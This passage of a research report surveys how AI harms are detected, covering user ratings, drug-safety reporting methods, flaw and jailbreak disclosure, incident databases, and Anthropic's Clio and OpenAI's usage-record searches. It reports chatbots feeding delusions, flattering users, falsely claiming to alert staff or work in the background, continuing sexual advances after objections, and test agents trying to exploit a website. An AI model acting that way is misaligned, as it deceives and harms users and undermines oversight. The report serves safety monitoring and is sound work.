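Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard, because an error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate, and many of the results count moderate and severe conversations together. They acknowledge that the rates are not precise.

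Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. The other two kinds were rarer. The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

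Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most still held it, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

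To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or made a value judgement against their own values.

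A company that looks for problems among its thumbs-down ratings could therefore miss harmful conversations that users like. As an invented example, suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all the conversations they rate, but to 90% of those that feed a delusion. The thumbs-down rate is then 20% overall but only 10% for the harmful conversations, so a reviewer who reads only thumbs-down conversations will find the delusions half as often as one who picks rated conversations at random.

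Some of the high ratings may have innocent explanations. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked a different part of it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply, and some may want someone else to decide for them. But if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, their ratings should have been lower.

Training on such ratings can make the problem worse, as it did when OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train an update to GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which score replies during training, had a similar effect. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer. This did not raise or lower the share of disempowering replies by much. The preference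 model was trained to score replies on honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favor disempowering replies as users' ratings did.

A company is more likely to find harms of this kind if it asks users again some weeks later or listens to the people around them. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies that follow users across several conversations. A relative who sees someone withdraw from the family may understand the problem first, but can't report it with the thumbs-down button.

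### What medicine knows about missing reports

In many countries, doctors voluntarily report suspected side effects to regulators, and researchers can check how many go unreported by examining patients' records or following patients closely. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

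Doctors also failed to report most of the serious reactions. In general practice, 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away. The national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the 674 cases that occurred over six years.

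A later estimate, *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017), compared reports in the American database with the number of side effects expected given how often doctors prescribed the drugs. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs, it was over 100%, which could happen if several people report the same case or if the expected number is too low.

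This variation is a bigger problem than a low average. If doctors always reported 6% of cases, a regulator could estimate the total by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. Given the range of reporting rates for statins, 30 reports could mean as few as 68 cases (30/0.44) or as many as 300,000 (30/0.0001).

Nobody has measured the equivalent share for chatbots across a range of harms. The 5% estimate for BlenderBot's inappropriate messages is close to the medical average, but this may well be a coincidence. The share is probably far lower for harms that users enjoy.

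### Finding complaints that are unusually common

Regulators can still learn something by comparing reports with one another, a method known as *disproportionality analysis*. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version. They compared the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the same share for other drugs:

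(a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d))

An AI company could compare models in the same way. In this invented example, some users complain that a chatbot falsely claimed to have contacted a human on their behalf:

| | This complaint | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | c = 20 | d = 9,980 | 10,000 |

The complaint makes up 3% of reports about the new model and 0.2% of reports about the others, so it is 15 times as common in reports about the new model. If it were equally common in reports about every model, only four or five of the 50 complaints would concern the new one.

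Evans and colleagues counted a result as a *signal*, meaning a possible hazard worth investigating, if there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. In the example, it is over 150. The method could flag the problem much earlier, since three such complaints among the first 100 reports about the new model would also give a ratio of 15 and pass all three tests.

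The method produced 481 signals when applied to British reports from 1996 to 1998 on 15 new drugs. Of these, 70% were known side effects, and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The other 17%, about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. Experts could manage to read that many, though some will have been false alarms.

The ratio does not show how common a harm is. Regulators often do not know how many people took a drug, and *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* notes that they cannot calculate the incidence without that number. AI companies are better placed because they can count each model's conversations and calculate reports per million conversations, though they would still not know how many cases went unreported.

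A high ratio also doesn't show that the model caused the harm. If lonely people are more likely to choose a particular chatbot, its users will report more loneliness whatever it tells them. News coverage, social media and lawsuits also change how often people report, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. After a newspaper story about chatbots and delusions, more users would probably recognise the problem and report it, even if it had not become more common.

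A ratio can also rise because a product has improved. If engineers fix the faults behind 700 of the other complaints about the new model, the same 30 complaints will make up 10% of its reports, and the ratio will jump from 15 to 50. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose from mid-2025. One possible reason they mention is that Claude made fewer basic mistakes, which gave users less reason to rate other conversations. A ratio can also stay low when a problem is widespread. If all chatbots flatter their users equally, the ratio for flattery will be about 1, which won't trigger an alarm.

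For an entirely new harm, the biggest obstacle is recognising that the 50 complaints describe the same thing, which someone has to do before the calculation. Drug regulators code reports with a standard dictionary, and some distinctions are lost. For example, one form of diabetes insipidus, a disorder that causes extreme thirst, begins in the brain, but the public databases file it under the general name, so researchers cannot separate it from the other forms.

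For these reasons, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) treats the ratio as a first filter. Experts then have to read the reports and check whether the side effect is already known. Under European guidelines, a side effect counts as "new" if it is missing from the official product information, even if doctors have known about it for years. The expert review often doesn't happen. According to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, nobody has verified the vast majority of the signals that researchers published in those years.

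### Are a few reports enough?

A company does not need to hear about every case. If each affected user has a 6% chance of reporting, as in the median study of side effects, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 50 users reports is

1 − 0.94^50 ≈ 95%

Even when few users respond, feedback forms can catch a widespread harm, as long as people notice it. If only one affected user in 1,000 reports it, about 3,000 cases give a 95% chance of at least one report.

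Someone also has to find the report of a new problem among all the others. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would collect ratings on 2 million of them if its users gave feedback as often as Google's developers. Staff can't read that many, so they have to take a sample or let a program choose, and a program that looks for known problems may miss a new one.

A few reports are most convincing when they describe something that rarely happens without the suspected cause. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports the best source for rare, serious conditions that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. By the same reasoning, two or three reports that a chatbot made up a call to its support team should be enough to start an investigation. Reports of depression are harder to interpret, because many people would have become depressed anyway.

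Gizmodo obtained a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT that Americans had sent to the Federal Trade Commission. There were only 93, few enough for one person to read in a day. Some were about subscriptions or bad advice on washing machines, but one from March 2025 said that ChatGPT was advising a man not to take his medication. In April, a user in Virginia reported going more than 24 hours without sleep for fear of assassins, after weeks of ChatGPT's stories about murder and surveillance.

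In another complaint from April, a chronically ill person in Pennsylvania told the government that ChatGPT had repeatedly said it had alerted human support staff and was contacting them every hour. Allan Brooks received a similar false promise, but he complained to OpenAI's support team. Anyone who had seen both complaints would have had good reason to suspect a fault that could affect others.

Some complaints point to a different problem from the one they describe. One person accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint" and hundreds of inventions. A clerk who sorted complaints by subject might file this one under intellectual property and overlook a person in trouble. Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints because the commission had removed the names.

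The evidence was therefore on file months before OpenAI publicly admitted the problem in August, but there is no sign that anyone found the problem through it. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, which covers about 200 complaints against several AI companies, explains that the FTC uses complaints to decide what to investigate but does not respond to each one. An FTC spokesperson would not say whether the commission was investigating any AI service. By contrast, several states began investigating Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after a lawsuit over a child's death by suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

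App-store reviews are public, so outsiders can search them without asking a company or government for access. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 reviews of the companion app Replika, written between 2017 and 2023. They kept the 35,105 negative ones and used GPT-3.5 to pick out complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The model flagged 1,040 reviews, and human readers rejected 240 of them as mistakes.

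The remaining 800 reviews contained details that a menu option such as "inappropriate" would not have recorded. In 177, the chatbot continued after the user objected, and in 85 it ignored safety settings or commands to stop. Another 93 described sexual advances used as a sales tactic, which a developer testing only for explicit content could easily miss.

But the researchers were looking for harassment that journalists had already reported, and they defined it in their instructions to GPT-3.5. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) took a more open approach and built a list of harmful behaviours from what Replika users had shared. Besides harassment, the list includes verbal abuse, encouragement of drug use and hints that the chatbot was spying on the user. In one example, Replika swore at a user who had just downvoted it.

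To save money on automatic labelling, Namvarpour and colleagues left out reviews longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words. This also limited what they could find, because a user who meets an unfamiliar problem may need more space to explain it.

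## How do outside reports become knowledge of a new risk?

A complaint usually describes one bad experience. To turn it into evidence of a fault in the system, somebody has to work out what triggers the problem, how often it happens and who is at risk. An outsider has to do this without the company's records. For ordinary software, security researchers have a routine called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker about a fault privately, allows a few months for a fix, and then publishes it. Several groups have been trying to set up something similar for AI.

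### What a flaw report contains

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *flaw* as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

The table shows what a good flaw report includes, using an invented example in which a chatbot falsely claims to have alerted human staff. ChatGPT made such a claim to Allan Brooks.

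| Part of the report | Why the developer needs it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | A model may behave differently in an app, on a website or inside another company's product | Model name and release, phone app, Canada, 3 May |
| Steps to reproduce | Staff have to see the fault for themselves | The full conversation, including the message that brings out the claim |
| How often it occurs | A single bad reply may be a fluke | 11 of 40 fresh attempts |
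| Who is affected | Staff have to decide what to fix first | People in distress who wait for help that is not coming |
| Which policy it breaks | The developer may otherwise say that the behaviour is intended | A published rule against deceiving users |

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Developers said they need to know the model's version, how the user accessed it and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A long form gives staff more information, but fewer people will finish it. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

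The last row of the table is hard to apply to an unknown unknown, because a developer who has never thought of a harm probably has no rule against it. The word "implicit" in the definition helps, since a reporter can argue that no developer would want a chatbot to feed a delusion, but the developer still has to agree.

### Why a bad reply proves less than a crash

An engineer can usually confirm a software bug by repeating the input that caused it. A language model's replies to the same input can vary, so a single repetition is weak evidence of whether a fault exists. A fault can also disappear because the company has changed the model without telling users.

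Suppose a developer admits that its model gives a harmful reply to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, and a tester sends in ten harmful replies. These don't show that the rate is higher than 1% unless the tester also says how many prompts it took, because 1,000 prompts would produce about ten failures at the admitted rate. Eight failures in 200 independent prompts would be strong evidence of a higher rate, since the chance of at least eight at 1% is about 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least five is about 5%. But if 100 people each try 200 prompts, about five of them will see five or more failures by luck, and these people are the most likely to send in a report.

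Even a harmful failure may not show that the developer's stated figures are wrong. In two incidents from 2023, lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT or Google's Bard had invented. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) ask whether such harms result from a known error rate or are signs of a deeper problem that needs its own warning.

### Two days of flaw reports at DEF CON

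McGregor and colleagues helped run a large trial of flaw reporting in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and replies. They submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

Each report had to show that the system did not match its *model card*, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the card. Software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not show the judges only the failures.

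The judges sent most reports back at the first check. Many hackers had submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful reply, much as they would demonstrate a security hole, but the judges wanted evidence of a systematic failure. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. They stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day because these were so easy to mass-produce.

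Volunteers took the participants' side in disputes and helped them improve their reports. One security engineer was annoyed at first by the rejections and later by the new rule on jailbreaks, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money awarded. The judges worked for the model's developer and that developer's partner, although Longpre and colleagues describe the panel as independent.

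A policy researcher noticed that the model card seemed to approve OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the card to rule out this use. The danger was already known, since the lawyers' cases were public and the Allen Institute had ruled out legal advice in another document that participants had not seen. The report brought this "unknown known" to the attention of the people who wrote the card.

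While working through the reports, the staff discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a fixed refusal, which made jailbreaks easier.

McGregor and colleagues concluded that companies should ask for reports of systematic failures but also give limited rewards for single examples, because the security engineer would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. They also wanted a way for participants to label replies as safe or unsafe by hand, and a public list of accepted reports. Most reports concerned the safety filter, so the judges needed a fairly narrow range of expertise. A company that takes reports from the general public may need lawyers, doctors and people who know other cultures to judge them. McGregor and colleagues suggested that a company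 unable to judge reports about a particular use should consider forbidding that use.

### The 2025 proposal for shared reporting

In 2025, 34 experts, including Longpre, proposed an industry-wide reporting system. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts, including a standard report form and a *safe harbour*. The form comes with rules of good conduct, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy. The safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith. Stanford HAI notes that researchers had earlier studied seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

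The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected developer and publicly track the repairs. A fault in one model often exists in others with similar training data or designs. An outsider who finds such a fault now has to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

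Parts of the proposal existed by late 2026. In January, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to waive terms of service that would restrict such research. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the promise covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests the same fault on five companies' models needs that promise from all five.

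Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free online form, after consulting 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It accepts any kind of flaw, which suits unfamiliar problems because reporters do not have to find a company whose rules already cover them. It also suggests who should receive the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demo in July, when the form could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

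### What companies accept, and what they object to

The companies' own arrangements for reporting jailbreaks are uneven. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific way to report them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, both rely on bounty programmes with vetting and confidentiality agreements, like the one for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing even faults that the company has fixed, unless it consents. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

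Google says such programmes are the wrong tool because fixing these problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback options in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and that Google's feedback options have no place to describe a method of attack. The case for confidentiality is stronger, because criminals can use a jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the company fixes it. That justifies delaying publication, but not permanent silence about a fault the company has repaired.

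Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies fear lawsuits, because a record of a reported danger could help a victim prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Fear of liability or a neglected inbox would explain this equally well. Both writers have a professional interest in better access. Gleave, for example, runs an organisation that tests models for developers.

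Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities, the company opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies about it and publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and covers only cyberattacks, a risk the company had already listed.

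### Two public collections of incidents

Researchers looking for patterns across companies rely mainly on public databases. The AI Incident Database records alleged harms and near misses involving AI. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what counts as an incident and group articles about the same one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. By mid-November, the incident numbers had reached 1828.

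The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much more automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event and passes on about 1,000 AI-related events a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label. Another model writes a summary, assigns a type of harm and looks for similar events already in the collection.

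In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in spring. That is more than 20 new entries a day, although the OECD gives the daily average as about 10 in one part of its explanation and 30 in another. Some of the hazards are only warnings, such as an entry dated 2 December that records Elon Musk saying in interviews that AI could lead to human extinction.

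The monitor also counts some events several times. It collects articles for four days after an event, so coverage after that may become a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage them. They found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained.

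### What journalists do not report

An event has to pass six steps to enter one of these databases. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record on. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and accept that it fits their definition of an incident. If half of the events that reached each step passed it, only 1.6% would get through all six (0.5⁶).

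Mengesha and colleagues expect reports of sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers to get through most easily. They expect reports of slow, widespread harm, such as a credit-scoring system penalising people in certain postcodes, to be much less likely to get through. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, gives dependency and subtle persuasion as examples of harms that rarely produce a single reportable event. None of the incidents came with a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on news coverage include too many cases from large, English-speaking companies.

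Which incidents get recorded also depends on who is looking for them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how an editor of the AI Incident Database noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and then searched the local press for older cases. The search produced a cluster of new entries about Kosovo, which Atherton warns readers not to treat as a measure of how common such harms were there.

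*Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that news-based databases are slow and tend to miss technical incidents that kill nobody. One exception came in late October 2026, when AI agents in a safety test run by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch published its own account, and the incident was in one such database by mid-November. Epoch knew how to investigate AI agents and had somewhere to publish, but it did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

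Mengesha and colleagues roughly measured how much is missing from the AI Incident Database. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which chatbots mishandled conversations about self-harm. They estimated from OpenAI's published figures that American users had about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates may be far too high, because they apply failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary use and assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But even if the 2025 estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations that year, compared with 12 entries in the database.

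The number of entries is also a poor guide to whether chatbots became more dangerous. Entries rose sixfold, but chatbots apparently became safer per conversation. By the same estimates, the share of conversations about self-harm or suicidal thoughts that chatbots mishandled fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of people's conversations seeking such help tripled from 4 million to 12 million.

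### How a new category appears

Like a feedback menu, software with a fixed list of harms cannot add a category by itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), for example, uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports along five existing classification schemes. The OECD's monitor may file an unfamiliar harm under "Other", as it did in December 2026 with a lawsuit by American parents who claim that Google's Gemini is eroding pupils' critical thinking. Somebody has to read the "Other" entries to notice whether several describe the same harm.

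Outside reports can take a long time to become knowledge of a new risk, as they did with the delusions that ChatGPT encouraged. The AI Incident Database has an entry about a California man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. The entry dates the event to 28 March 2025, the same month that OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from users. The database's editors didn't assign the case its number, 1569, until some time between May and July 2026, more than a year later. It may not have been their first case of this kind, since they were also catching up on older reports.

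Atherton's summary of that period groups the case with ten others under "Chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm, or violence risks". The heading also covers help with planning attacks, dangerous advice and children's exposure to sexual content. Delusions appear in the description but have no heading of their own, so a reader who looked only at the totals would not see them.

Cases can be put in a separate category once somebody defines it. Mengesha and colleagues began their study of self-harm by defining the people they were studying, what exposed those people to the risk, which harmful event to count and over what period. A language model could then search the database for matching cases. The researchers acknowledge that their method will not identify new ways that AI causes harm, because an analyst has to think of the question first.

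Their results also show that a company's findings can enter the public record. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people and three reported safety tests. The other three described wider patterns, and one of these drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

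## Can new failures be found in usage records?

An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. AI companies hold *usage records*, the stored conversations and actions of their models, which include failures that nobody reported. Staff cannot read them all, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each developed a way to search them without starting from a list of failures. Anthropic's software groups similar conversations and shows the groups to an analyst. OpenAI uses AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then asks the judges whether the model was to blame.

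### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's tool, which the company made public in December 2024. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and records several attributes, which Anthropic calls *facets*. Some are counts, such as the number of turns. Others are short answers to a question, such as what task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out private details.
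2. The software turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A larger model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a description.
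4. The model arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad subjects down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. An analyst explores the groups on a map and can colour them by another attribute, such as language.

In one chat from WildChat, the public collection of chats, a player asked about tactics in a Roblox game. Clio put the chat in a group about competitive gaming strategies. That group was part of a broader one about gaming and sports business, which was itself part of one about media and entertainment.

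The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which groups will appear, but must choose the question in the first step. If the question is about the user's task, a chat in which the model lied about tax will be grouped with one in which it gave good tax advice. A new fault in the model's behaviour could then be scattered across hundreds of groups, with only a few examples in each.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects. Clio sorted them into small groups and then matched each group to one of the 20 subjects. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality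 of the test conversations. The 20 subjects averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, so the result is weak evidence of how well Clio would place a subject that comes up only five times.

Staff also compared 200 summaries with the real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long, multi-topic conversations sometimes left out some topics.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, including $45 for the first step, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. The estimate assumes that each conversation is about 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words, and that its summary is a tenth as long. Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran to about a million words, and a 75-word summary of it might have recorded only that a man was working on a mathematical formula.

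### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter post about the tool, dates its best-known find to late September 2024, when many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and the company removed the network. Other groups of conversations led staff to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to people reselling access to Claude.

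Anthropic also ran Clio at times when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff used Clio to look for harms they had not anticipated. Tamkin and colleagues describe no unexpected harm, but they write that the results helped refine the safeguards and led to action against some accounts. Before the American elections that year, most of the activity staff removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already banned.

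Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. A model rated how worrying each conversation was, and staff looked for groups of conversations where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation of it. They also wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

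Spam, sexual content and election misuse were on Anthropic's list, so these finds were mostly new ways of causing listed harms. Many also involved users misusing Anthropic's service rather than Claude harming users.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a companion to Clio that typically produces one report per user. A model summarises each interaction, and a second pass combines hundreds of these summaries. This can expose a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks that each look innocent. The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. These attempts probably came from testers, since the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues report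 seeing outside known red teaming was some advertising spam.

### New questions for the same tool

Anthropic has since used Clio to study Claude's own behaviour, including in the research on disempowerment. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users had pushed back against Claude's answers (18%, compared with 9% when they had not).

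Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for two new models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The test had the models continue real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user. Much else had changed between the models, so Anthropic does not attribute a specific share of the improvement to the new examples. Sycophancy was already a well-known fault by 2026, but the study showed where it was concentrated, which an average over all conversations would have hidden.

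In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and published a trial in which outsiders chose the questions. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reports that the Stanford group found people handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. This unexpected finding about how people use Claude would give a developer that tests mainly on low-stakes tasks reason to reconsider its tests.

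### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

OpenAI's method starts from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for those in which the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judges then check whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change, and support their diagnosis with quotations. Finally, the method groups the diagnoses by theme.

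Mood is only a way of choosing which conversations to examine, and OpenAI does not use it here as a training target.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request could have meant deleting certain cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed entire rows, and did not ask for confirmation or suggest a backup. The user ran the macro and complained that it had deleted all their data. The code did what it was written to do, so a judge that read it without the complaint would have had little reason to object.

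Another user waited several hours after ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. When the user asked about progress, ChatGPT contradicted its earlier reports and eventually admitted that it could not work in the background. The judge inferred that ChatGPT had made false claims because its successive statements did not match.

Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes the search more efficient, but it could still miss most violations. Suppose that mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that these are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. Their share of all conversations with violations is then

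(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%

The other 82% would be in conversations that the judges never examined, and would include many of the harms that users enjoy. A judge might have caught Brooks's conversation once he stopped believing in his discovery, but people who still believe in theirs give no such signal.

Sheahan also tested the judges on a mixture of real and red-teaming conversations, with harmful cases deliberately overrepresented. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and human experts provided the correct answers. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at rating their severity. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work.

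As a further check, the judges compared three generations of ChatGPT without being told what differences to expect. They found GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better at following instructions. Users and OpenAI, in its own tests, had already noticed these differences. The agreement is good evidence that the judges respond to real features of a model, but it doesn't show that they would find one nobody had noticed.

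### Were the failures new?

Sheahan's title promises "unknown" misalignments. The post gives seven examples and compares each one with OpenAI's rules:

| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted | Relation to OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Described the wrong earthquake, using outdated sources | Questioned the answer several times | Broke a rule about uncertainty |
| Coached a user who wanted to make a girl cry | Grew anxious about getting a reply from her | Broke a rule against negativity towards individuals |
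| Promised work in the background | Grew frustrated after hours of waiting | Broke rules about honesty |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter | Grew frustrated when they failed | Broke a rule about being open about its confidence |
| Wrote a macro that deleted entire rows | Was surprised and annoyed | Minor breach of a rule about uncertainty |
| Ended eight messages in a row with the same question | Asked it to stop | Borderline breach of a rule against redundant text |
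| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a possible scam | Made increasingly intense pleas for money | Probably no breach by the model; the user may have broken the usage policy |

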